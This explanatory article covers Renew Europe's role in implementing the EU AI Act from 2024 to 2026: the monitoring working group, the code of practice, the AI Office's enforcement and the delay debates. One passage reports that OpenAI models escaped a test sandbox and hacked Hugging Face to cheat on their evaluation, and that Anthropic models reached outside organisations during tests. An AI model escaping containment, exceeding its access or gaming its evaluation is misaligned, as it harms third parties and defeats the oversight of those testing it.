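# Renew Europe and the implementation of the EU AI Act since 2024

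## Renew Europe after the 2024 elections and Parliament's AI Act working group

Renew Europe is the liberal and centrist political group in the European Parliament. In *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), the group describes itself as pro-European and as fighting for civil rights while securing growth and jobs. Two of its members have held lead posts on the AI Act. Dragoș Tudorache of Romania was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the original text. In October 2024, Michael McNamara of Ireland became co-chair of Parliament's working group that monitors how the Commission and the member states implement the Act, and in 2026 he was one of two lead negotiators on the law that amended it.

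Renew's members belong to different national parties, or to none, and do not always agree. A statement about the Act by McNamara or another Renew member is that member's own position unless the group has adopted it.

### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The Commission proposed the Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk systems, and the third covers systems with transparency duties only, such as chatbots, whose users must know that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, which the Act barely regulates.

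An AI system can count as high-risk if it serves a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also qualify if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, as in robot-assisted surgery.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set the main duties. A company that sells software for sorting CVs, for example, must identify and reduce the risks its system poses to applicants, and keep doing so for as long as the system is in use. It must check its training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, and build the software to log its own operation. It must also give the employer who buys the software usable instructions and ensure that a person can oversee and override the system. The software must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before putting it on the market,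 the company must assess whether it meets these requirements, in most listed areas through an internal check, and register it in an EU database. The employer's duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system.

Much of this is general language. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, are supposed to turn it into requirements an engineer can test, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply.

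During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, which the Commission's original proposal did not cover (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Providers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers can show compliance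 with these rules by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025.

Enforcement follows the same division. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, including most high-risk ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI that EU institutions themselves use, a smaller third domain that the office's head, Wiewiórowski, described in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026).

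National implementation started slowly. In *Le règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a report to the Belgian parliament, Keuten (2026) recorded figures that Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and the working group's other co-chair, gave to national parliamentarians in April 2026. By March, only eight member states had named the authority that serves as central contact point, though they had been required to do so since August 2025. Germany and Lithuania had chosen a single authority, Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among sectoral regulators under one coordinator, and Austria and Croatia had named nobody.

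The Act's duties were to arrive in stages. Under the text of 2024, the main dates were these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models; governance rules; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including those for listed high-risk uses; fines for providers of general-purpose models |
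| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The AI omnibus, the amending law of 2026, moved the two dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When the working group first met, the 2024 timetable still applied, and the earliest bans were due to take effect in little more than three months.

### A smaller group and a new lead member

Renew held 102 of Parliament's 705 seats before the June 2024 elections and 77 of 720 when the new Parliament first sat in July. Its share of seats fell from about 14 per cent to under 11, and it dropped from third-largest group to fifth. Tudorache, who had led the AI Act negotiations for Renew alongside Benifei of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), left Parliament at the end of the old term, and Renew had to replace him. The S&D were better placed on the AI Act because Benifei returned.

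On 14 October 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported that Sophie Wilmès, a former Belgian prime minister, was Renew's frontrunner to co-chair the working group with Benifei. Two days later the post had gone to McNamara, following a decision at an internal Renew meeting, according to *Michael McNamara appointed co-chair of European Parliament's AI working group* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

McNamara was then three months into his first term as MEP for Ireland South. He had sat in the Irish parliament for Clare from 2011 to 2016 and again from 2020 to 2024. *Michael McNamara*, a profile by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also lists two committees he chaired there, on the response to COVID-19 and on drug use. He therefore had experience running parliamentary inquiries, but had not spent years working on the text of the Act as Benifei had. He sits on the European Parliament's committee on civil liberties,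 justice and home affairs (LIBE) and is a substitute on its industry committee. He belongs to Renew in the European Parliament but has no national party, and his local paper, The Clare Echo, called him an independent when it reported the appointment.

### How the working group came about

The plan for the working group predates McNamara's appointment by some months. Bertuzzi (2024) reported it in July, a week before the Act entered into force, in *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*. Parliament already had similar groups for the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two recent laws on online platforms, partly to keep political pressure on the Commission. CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation* also named two specific concerns, the transparency of staffing at the new AI Office and civil society's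 role in implementation.

LIBE and IMCO, the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, share the working group, having jointly handled the Act in the previous term. Their coordinators, who manage committee business for each political group, decided to create it. Benifei co-chairs it for IMCO and McNamara for LIBE. Several other members took part in the original negotiations, and the committees on legal affairs, industry and culture also have seats. Early members included Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, and Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirate Party.

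The working group first met in Strasbourg on 24 October 2024. McNamara reported on the meeting to LIBE on 21 November and took questions from the committee, according to *Regulamento IA*, a copy of LIBE's web page on the working group. The working group met again in Brussels on 4 December.

### Closed meetings, public reports

The group meets about once a month. In *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, Kroet expected most of its discussions to take place behind closed doors. In practice, members question officials or outside experts in private, and a co-chair later reports to one of the parent committees in a public session. The European Parliament lists nine such reports between January 2025 and February 2026.

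The meeting of 4 February 2026, for example, had two panels. The first dealt with Article 50 of the Act, which requires that people be able to recognise AI-generated or manipulated content, including deepfakes. The AI Office had set up two groups of experts to write a voluntary code, separate from the one for general-purpose models, on how companies can meet that duty. The drafters discussed their progress with the members while the code was still unfinished and comments from Parliament had the best chance of changing it. In the second panel, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, presented the AI omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November, and debated it with the members. The next public report to committee came on 25 February.

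Wiewiórowski was the guest a month after that meeting, and his office published his speech. Before the bans took effect in February 2025, his office had written to all EU institutions asking them to check their AI for prohibited practices and to stop any they found. No institution reported any. A voluntary survey of potentially high-risk systems found the largest concentrations in employment and in policing, borders and justice. Both results rely on the institutions' own disclosures, and Wiewiórowski called the approach "soft". They gave the group, whose task is to find out whether enforcement works, a useful first overview but rather weak evidence of compliance.

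McNamara and Benifei have also used the group to hold exchanges with national parliaments, first in December 2025 and again on 15 April 2026. The April meeting was about regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which a company can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's guidance before selling it. A Portuguese member said that his country had given market surveillance to its telecoms regulator, which did not yet have the expertise. An Italian member said that parliamentarians often struggle to find out how much progress their own government has made. Keuten, who attended for Belgium, said that sandboxes were still mostly a buzzword there.

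In his contribution, McNamara argued that uneven national enforcement had been one of the weaknesses of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and had hurt companies operating in Europe. He said the drafters of the AI Act had tried to avoid repeating this problem. He also wanted the EU to involve national parliaments earlier, while a law was still being developed, because they too often received rules they doubted were workable.

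The public sees only part of the working group's activity. The group's report had a fifteen-minute slot on LIBE's agenda of 8 June 2026. Unless a guest publishes a text, outsiders rely largely on a co-chair's summary to learn what the AI Office told the members, and have little way to judge how hard the members pressed.

### What the group can and cannot do

When he took the post, McNamara told The Clare Echo that the role was "to ensure that the Commission are doing what was envisaged" when the Act passed. The group's tools are more limited than "ensure" suggests. Its stated purpose is to monitor and scrutinise, but LIBE's description lists no formal powers for doing so, and the Act does not mention the group.

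The working group can invite officials, ask them questions and make its criticisms public. It was already doing so on 27 January 2025, when Benifei reported to IMCO on the AI Act and a colleague reported on the Digital Markets Act. Agence Europe covered the main complaints in *European Parliament's monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. But the group cannot compel the AI Office to hand over documents. Unlike a committee of inquiry, which Parliament can set up to investigate alleged breaches of EU law, it has no formal right to request evidence. It also cannot amend the Act, because that requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both Parliament and the Council.

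The working group also cannot block a Commission decision, though Parliament as a whole has some power to do so, depending on the type of decision. The Commission can change certain parts of the Act by delegated act, such as the list of high-risk uses or the computing threshold for systemic risk. Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council then have three months, extendable by another three, to object, and an objection from either prevents the measure from entering into force. Parliament needs a majority of all its members in plenary to object. For implementing acts, which set out how to apply the law uniformly, Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Commission must then review its draft but may keep it. Neither procedure covers guidelines or the AI Office's decisions on individual companies.

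After the group's first meeting, Electron Libre found it unclear how far Parliament meant to influence the implementing acts then in preparation. The group's influence comes through its members, who also sit on the committees that write the amendments, rather than through formal powers. The clearest case came in January 2026, when LIBE chose the working group's co-chair to lead its work on the omnibus, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported.

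Whether McNamara still held both roles at the end of that year is harder to establish. The working group was active in June 2026, when the LIBE agenda already mentioned (European Parliament, 2026) scheduled its report, and McNamara was co-chair at the April meeting with national parliaments. Later descriptions of him omit the group. The author's note to *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026), an opinion piece from July, mentions the omnibus and a delegation for South Asia. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), which covers a plenary debate on 22 October, identifies him only as rapporteur on the omnibus. Editors choose the title that suits the story, so neither omission shows that he had stepped down. He was still a Renew member working on AI on 10 November, when he spoke at Renew's seminar on chatbots and children. It is plausible but unconfirmed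 that he was still co-chair by then, and it is also unconfirmed whether the working group met that autumn.

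## Scrutiny of the general-purpose AI code of practice and the AI Office

Much of the working group's early scrutiny concerned the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 participants, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They began in September 2024, published drafts in November, December and March, and missed a deadline in May 2025. The Commission received the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it explains began to apply.

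### The three chapters

The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, a provider records information about its model on a standard form. The AI Office and national authorities see the parts meant for them only if they ask and state a legal basis. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Under the copyright chapter, a provider adopts a policy, makes named staff responsible for it, and promises not to bypass paywalls when it collects training data. Its web crawlers must also skip sites known for piracy, as Andrews explained in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

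The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A signatory must set out how it looks for systemic risks, how much risk it will accept, and what it will do to reduce the rest. It must also estimate when its future models might pass the highest risk tiers.

A company that does not sign the code must show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), X accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

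### The lawmakers' case against the third draft

The working group asked for changes from the first draft onward. In December 2024, Benifei told IMCO that the group wanted a clearer method for identifying systemic risk. It also wanted providers to have an independent expert assess those risks and the measures against them, as Stieffatre reported in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. By February, he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data and about what companies building on a model could learn about it, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

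The third draft, in March 2025, caused a larger dispute. Under the first draft, providers were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second replaced this with large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, and both drafts included large-scale discrimination. The third moved risks to rights and democracy to a list "for potential consideration", so providers could choose whether to assess them. Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, traced these changes and published the protest letter that followed.

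Eight of the Act's negotiators sent that letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, on 25 March. The signatory from Renew was Svenja Hahn, a German member and former IMCO shadow rapporteur on the Act. Benifei and members from the EPP and the Greens also signed, as did Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council. McNamara, who was not in Parliament during the negotiations, did not sign. Hahn signed as a former negotiator, so her signature was not a decision by the Renew group.

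The lawmakers argued that the third draft made part of a legal duty optional, because the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The lawmakers attributed the error to a confusion between two steps in the Act. The first step determines whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk category, based on its capabilities, size or reach. In the second, the provider of a model in that category must examine the systemic risks it poses. According to the lawmakers, the drafters had used the capabilities test from the first step to shorten the list of risks in the second. On their reading, if a model qualifies because its training took an enormous amount of computation, its provider must also check for mass discrimination, even though a much weaker model could discriminate too.

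Finally, the lawmakers argued on constitutional grounds that a voluntary code cannot remove a duty that Parliament and the Council agreed, because under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice only the legislature can adopt the essential rules of a law. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it removed such a duty.

The lawmakers' legal argument is good but incomplete. They did not quote the part of Article 3(65) of the Act that also defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This wording gives the drafters some support for concentrating on dangers that only very capable models create. The same definition names rights, so the lawmakers had a stronger case for saying that rights could not be optional as a category than for saying that the code could not filter risks any further.

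Neither the Commission nor the drafters publicly answered the argument at the time. A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that it would reserve its position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the experts and a former liberal MEP, noted the letter's strong wording about the law's scope and said the drafters looked forward to further discussion. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day the letter went out and afterwards thought there was room for improvement.

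### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include large American technology companies, also accused the drafters of departing from the Act, but by going beyond it. In its response to the final text, CCIA Europe (2025) called the safety measures clearer than before but still too prescriptive, and gave external evaluations as an example. It thought the copyright chapter had got worse, since it now included complaint procedures, specific requirements for search engines and vague plans for new ways to opt out of training, all of which CCIA considered outside the Act's remit. The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which models the rules cover, and CCIA wanted companies to have more time to comply.

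These complaints are compatible with those of the lawmakers, because a code can require too little on fundamental rights and too much on copyright. CCIA's claim that signatories are worse off than companies that stay out is harder to judge. It depends on how much evidence the AI Office will require from a company like Meta, which has to prove compliance without the code, and there are no enforcement decisions yet that would show this.

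### McNamara's letter and his statement in July 2025

In July, McNamara joined Benifei, Axel Voss of the EPP, and the Greens Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in a second letter to the Commission, about the final text. They alleged that the Commission had allowed late changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. They asked how due process could be safeguarded "if the European Parliament was not consulted on such significant changes", when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. Andrews reported the letter together with the code's publication.

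On 16 July 2025, McNamara and Benifei published a statement as co-chairs of the European Parliament working group, calling the code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They acknowledged the lobbying and time pressure behind it, but thought it balanced the concerns of industry and civil society. They urged every provider to sign the code and implement it in full, and said its value would depend on the AI Office's monitoring, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

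A member can consistently object to how the code was drafted, and to the late cuts made to it, and still prefer that companies sign it. With the rules due to apply on 2 August, rejecting the code would have left providers without an agreed way to show compliance. The statement also did not withdraw the complaint.

The co-chairs praised the code's balance on transparency and risk monitoring, although the letter had alleged that late changes did damage in these and other areas. By publicly endorsing the code within days, they also reduced whatever pressure the letter put on the Commission. Benifei's position shifted more than McNamara's, since in March he had asked Virkkunen to reject a weak code. The complaint about consultation was political, because the Act gives Parliament no vote on codes of practice.

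Scrutiny seems to have restored to the text part of what was lost in the third draft. Under the final safety chapter, every signatory must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not among the four, but risks to them are one of the types a signatory must consider when it decides which other systemic risks its model poses. This requirement is stronger than a list of risks that a provider may choose to consider, but weaker than the automatic duty the March signatories wanted.

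The final code also provides for external evaluation, which the working group had requested in December 2024. Benifei told Andrews that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. His account is plausible given the timing, but civil society groups were also pressing the drafters, and the two influences cannot be separated. According to the July letter, the lawmakers lost on public transparency.

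### The AI Office as enforcer

Since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn, and can fine providers up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027. The AI omnibus gave the office further powers over certain AI systems.

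According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), technical dialogue with providers remains the "first tool of choice", and the AI Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. The procedure for using these powers came slightly late, in an implementing regulation on how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

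The office has few people for this work. In June, Virkkunen told Parliament that it employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, a Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. These small differences may only reflect staff turnover.

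Reports also conflict on the AI Office's new recruits. Fortune (2026) wrote at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the 2027 budget. Even with them, the office would be well short of what some outsiders recommend. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

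The first serious test came before the powers did. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reported that they did so to cheat on their own evaluation. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The main steps since then were these:

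| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 26 August | Press reports make the requests public |
| 9 October | The Act's scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

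Reports differ on some of these steps. The date of 24 August comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers and so had direct knowledge. It fits Virkkunen's remark to Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, in the United States, Europe and Asia. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported requests to dozens of companies on 1 September, probably later news of the same round.

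Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises the Euractiv interview, reports that the questions sent to more than 30 companies were about copyright, while security questions went to selected developers of the most advanced models. The security questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of models after release.

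It is less clear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) first reported the story on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October. But in October Virkkunen described the first requests in terms similar to the security questions of August, so the two companies may have received some of these questions earlier.

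As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal case. Bloomberg's sources expected one in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Headlines from October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies therefore describe an earlier, less formal stage.

### Whether the Act covers testing before release

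The companies' best defence is likely to be Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, and Constantin cites lawyers who think the exemption covers them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times similarly called the Hugging Face case a murky area for enforcement.

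The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that accidentally escapes and breaks into a real company is operating outside the laboratory, but its escape fits the definition badly.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, so at least one duty clearly applies before release. The July *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* state that companies must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. On this approach, the break-ins could count as a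 failure to assess risk during internal research, which is how Bloomberg's sources described the possible case.

The difficulty remains, because a company could meet a duty to have tested a model by its release without having tested it safely. The Commission would have an easier case if the models under test, or earlier versions with the same weaknesses, were already on sale in the EU, because the exemption covers only work before release. If they were not, a fine would depend on reading the word "development" in Article 55 as an exception to a rather broadly worded exemption. The EU courts might well have to decide.

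### What Renew members have said

McNamara has said little in public about this dispute. The reports on the August requests, the possible investigations, and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic quote neither him nor any other Renew member. Voss made the sharpest criticism from the parties that usually support the Commission, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. McNamara took his clearest position on the office in July 2025, when he and Benifei said that the code would be worth only as much as its enforcement. He may have pressed officials harder in the working group's closed meetings, but there is no public record of it.

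McNamara was more forthcoming on global rules. When Parliament debated international AI governance on 22 October 2026, he said that "we have to start talking to people that we don't agree with", by which he meant China. He also wanted the EU to talk to the United States, which he called "sometimes allies". Soares reported that others in the debate went further. Lagodinsky proposed a treaty on AI restraint modelled on arms control, and Voss proposed an inspection regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory testing before release. In the quoted remarks, McNamara supported negotiation but did not specify what an agreement should contain.

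The same debate split the groups over liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove in court that an AI system had harmed them, partly by giving them access to evidence. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 and blamed resistance from national governments. Socialists and Greens wanted such rules back, and van Sparrentak asked for a law that would also cover testing and development. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Arba Kokalari of the EPP replied that the AI Act was enough. Benifei has argued that fines under the Act punish companies but do not compensate victims. Neither Soares nor Stanciuc quotes a Renew member on the question.

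Renew came closer to the question of liability at its seminar on 10 November, which was mainly about children who use chatbots as companions. McNamara said that parents may see what a chatbot told their child but can hardly find out how the company designed it to respond to a child in distress. He argued that the people who made those choices should be able to explain how they tested for the risks. The withdrawn AI liability directive addressed a similar problem of evidence, but McNamara did not call for its return in the remarks that Renew published. The group noted that the Commission had promised to assess whether a new proposal was warranted, and suggested that the assessment consider how easily families can seek redress. It did not say whether it wants a new liability law.

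## Positions within and around Renew on delaying and simplifying the Act

The rules for high-risk systems, due to apply from 2 August 2026, divided Renew's members more openly than the code of practice had. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its AI omnibus, to postpone these rules and loosen some of the Act's duties. The rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance support were available, or twelve months after for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The omnibus was part of a wider digital package that included a separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws.

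### McNamara's case for a limited delay

In his July 2026 opinion piece, McNamara argued that industry "could not reasonably comply with rules" while the standards for demonstrating compliance did not exist, and that member states were not prepared either. But he distrusted the Commission's choice of an omnibus law. He wrote that such laws can "quietly erode hard-won protections" under lobbying pressure and sometimes weaken rules without simplifying them, and that the Commission had prepared no impact assessment for this one.

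McNamara's earlier statements mostly fit this position. In February 2025 he said the EU acknowledged a degree of overregulation and the Commission wanted to simplify the Act (Mathew C S, 2025, *EU's AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation*). At an IAPP event that year he called the Act "very far from perfect" and a delay "acceptable", but warned that a long one would deprive the law of momentum. The Commission was then considering a pause for general-purpose models (Duball, *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*), so he was not yet talking about the high-risk rules. When he became rapporteur in January 2026, he said that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability".

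His position on delay hardly changed. He tolerated a short delay in 2025 and defended one in 2026 because the standards were missing. He sounds more wary of simplification in 2026 than in February 2025, but the earlier report is a one-sentence paraphrase and may describe the mood in Brussels rather than his own opinion.

### Renew's letter of November 2025

Renew wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on 12 November 2025, a week before the proposal and after a draft had leaked. Renew Europe's letter, *Digital Package* (2025), was signed by the group's president Valérie Hayer, its vice-president Irena Joveva, Svenja Hahn, McNamara, and Moritz Körner, a German member of LIBE. They wrote in the group's name but reserved its position on the final proposals.

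Most of the letter is about the GDPR. The signatories objected, for example, to a change that would have removed special protection from sensitive facts a company infers about someone, such as their health or sexual orientation.

Their one specific objection on the AI Act was to the Commission's plan to drop a registration requirement. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it serves a listed use, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must still enter the system in an EU database. If this requirement were dropped, they warned, providers could exempt themselves "without any public trace or scrutiny". They also asked for proper consultation and an impact assessment.

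Stieffatre, in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission’s plan*, summarised the letter as a plea not to weaken control of the riskiest AI systems. The letter asks in general terms that the changes leave fundamental rights protection intact, but its one example concerns systems whose providers say they are not high-risk. The letter does not mention delay.

The Commission dropped the change to the definition of sensitive data but kept the plan to end registration. In a statement on the day of the proposal, Renew credited its letter for the dropped change (Aziz-Rohlje, 2025, *Digital Omnibus*). The group wanted changes to the AI Act to simplify how it works "without diminishing its policy objectives", and again took no position on delay. The members quoted in the statement already differed in emphasis. Hahn welcomed "much needed simplification", while Fabienne Keller, the group's coordinator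 in LIBE, was more worried about privacy and fundamental rights.

### Disagreement over the dates

McNamara wrote Parliament's draft report with Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP. It contained only what the two could agree on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, so members put their own preferences into amendments. European Parliament's *Amendementen 318* (2026), a collection of amendments from February, includes these proposals for when the high-risk rules should start:

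| Proposed by | Listed high-risk uses | AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Sandro Gozi and Stéphanie Yon-Courtin (Renew) | 2 August 2026 (no delay) | 2 August 2027 (no delay) |
| The Left | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2027 |
| Keller (Renew) | 2 February 2027 | 2 August 2027 (no delay) |
| Greens | 2 July 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Benifei and other S&D members | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 (no delay) |
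| Voss (EPP) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Hahn and seven others (Renew) | 2 June 2028 | 2 February 2029 |
| Christian Doleschal (EPP) | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2029 |

Renew members proposed both the earliest dates in the table and nearly the latest. Those who signed with Hahn included Körner, Sophie Wilmès and Cynthia Ní Mhurchú. Wilmès was once the favourite for McNamara's post in the working group, and Ní Mhurchú is Irish, like McNamara.

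McNamara and five other Renew members, including Keller, wanted to remove the Commission's confirmation as the trigger. Their amendment gives no dates, but a companion amendment suggests that they accepted the Commission's outer limits. Under the companion amendment, the Commission would have to write "common specifications", an official substitute for the harmonised standards, if those standards were still missing in January 2027. The deadlines would be 2 June 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products, exactly six and twelve months, respectively, before the Commission's final dates.

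The two wings also disagreed about marking AI-generated content. McNamara's wing rejected the extra six months that the Commission wanted to give existing systems, whereas Hahn's wanted to give all providers until August 2027.

### The case for going further

Hahn and her co-signatories supported the later dates because, they said, industry needed more time to apply the rules properly. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, argued for a delay at greater length in *AI omnibus* (2026). It considers the delay unavoidable but thinks the content of the Act needs a much deeper revision, and it says that combining the two in one urgent law "forces co-legislators to choose urgency over quality". EU laws took about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39, but the omnibus had to pass within a few months. DigitalEurope therefore asked for a quick law on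 the dates alone, followed by a proper reform, including moving AI rules for products into product law and removing duplicate impact assessments.

McNamara and DigitalEurope both thought the process was too fast. McNamara feared that haste would weaken protections, while DigitalEurope feared that it would leave too many burdens in place.

Kokalari wanted a delay and simpler rules. In the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, she said Europe should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". One of her amendments would have made innovation and competitiveness guiding principles for the AI Office and national authorities.

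After negotiators reached a deal on the omnibus, Bitkom welcomed the postponement on behalf of German digital companies in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act*, but wanted the relief agreed for machinery extended to medical devices and radio equipment. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought the EU had only gained time.

João Cotrim de Figueiredo, a Portuguese member of Renew, said in November 2026 that the EU should keep reviewing its laws and "simplify them further". He was visiting the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, a trip described in Renew Europe's *Beating AI defeatism* (2026). "We cannot regulate our way up the AI ladder," he added, noting that Europe has 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and America 78 per cent. He named no provision of the AI Act. The visit also gave little evidence against the Act.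 The lost opportunity that researchers described was a European model two companies wanted to train there, and it failed because of state aid rules. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, complained of red tape on the same visit but wanted to amend data protection laws, so his remarks relate to the data omnibus and do not show what he thinks of the AI Act.

### The case for as little delay as possible

Civil society groups criticised the digital package before the Commission had published it. In Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, 127 organisations warned of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". The S&D Group also warned of the risk of deregulation in *Safeguarding Europe’s Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025), and the Greens objected to lighter duties for risky systems.

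By February, however, all three groups to Renew's left were proposing some delay. Gozi and Yon-Courtin, both from Renew, and the Czech member Kateřina Konečná were among the few members who wanted to delete the delay altogether.

The Left's amendment contained a good argument for a partial delay. Duties that do not depend on technical standards would have applied from August 2026, as far as compliance was possible. These included the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, some of which must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. An employer can train someone to supervise a CV-sorting tool without a European standard for the software. The employer does need usable instructions from the provider, and the amendment would have applied the provider's duty to supply them from the same date.

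### Systems sold before the new dates

Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens objected that a delay would let some systems escape the high-risk rules for good. He called Article 111 of the Act "a loophole" and "a weak spot" in an interview for Soares's *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026).

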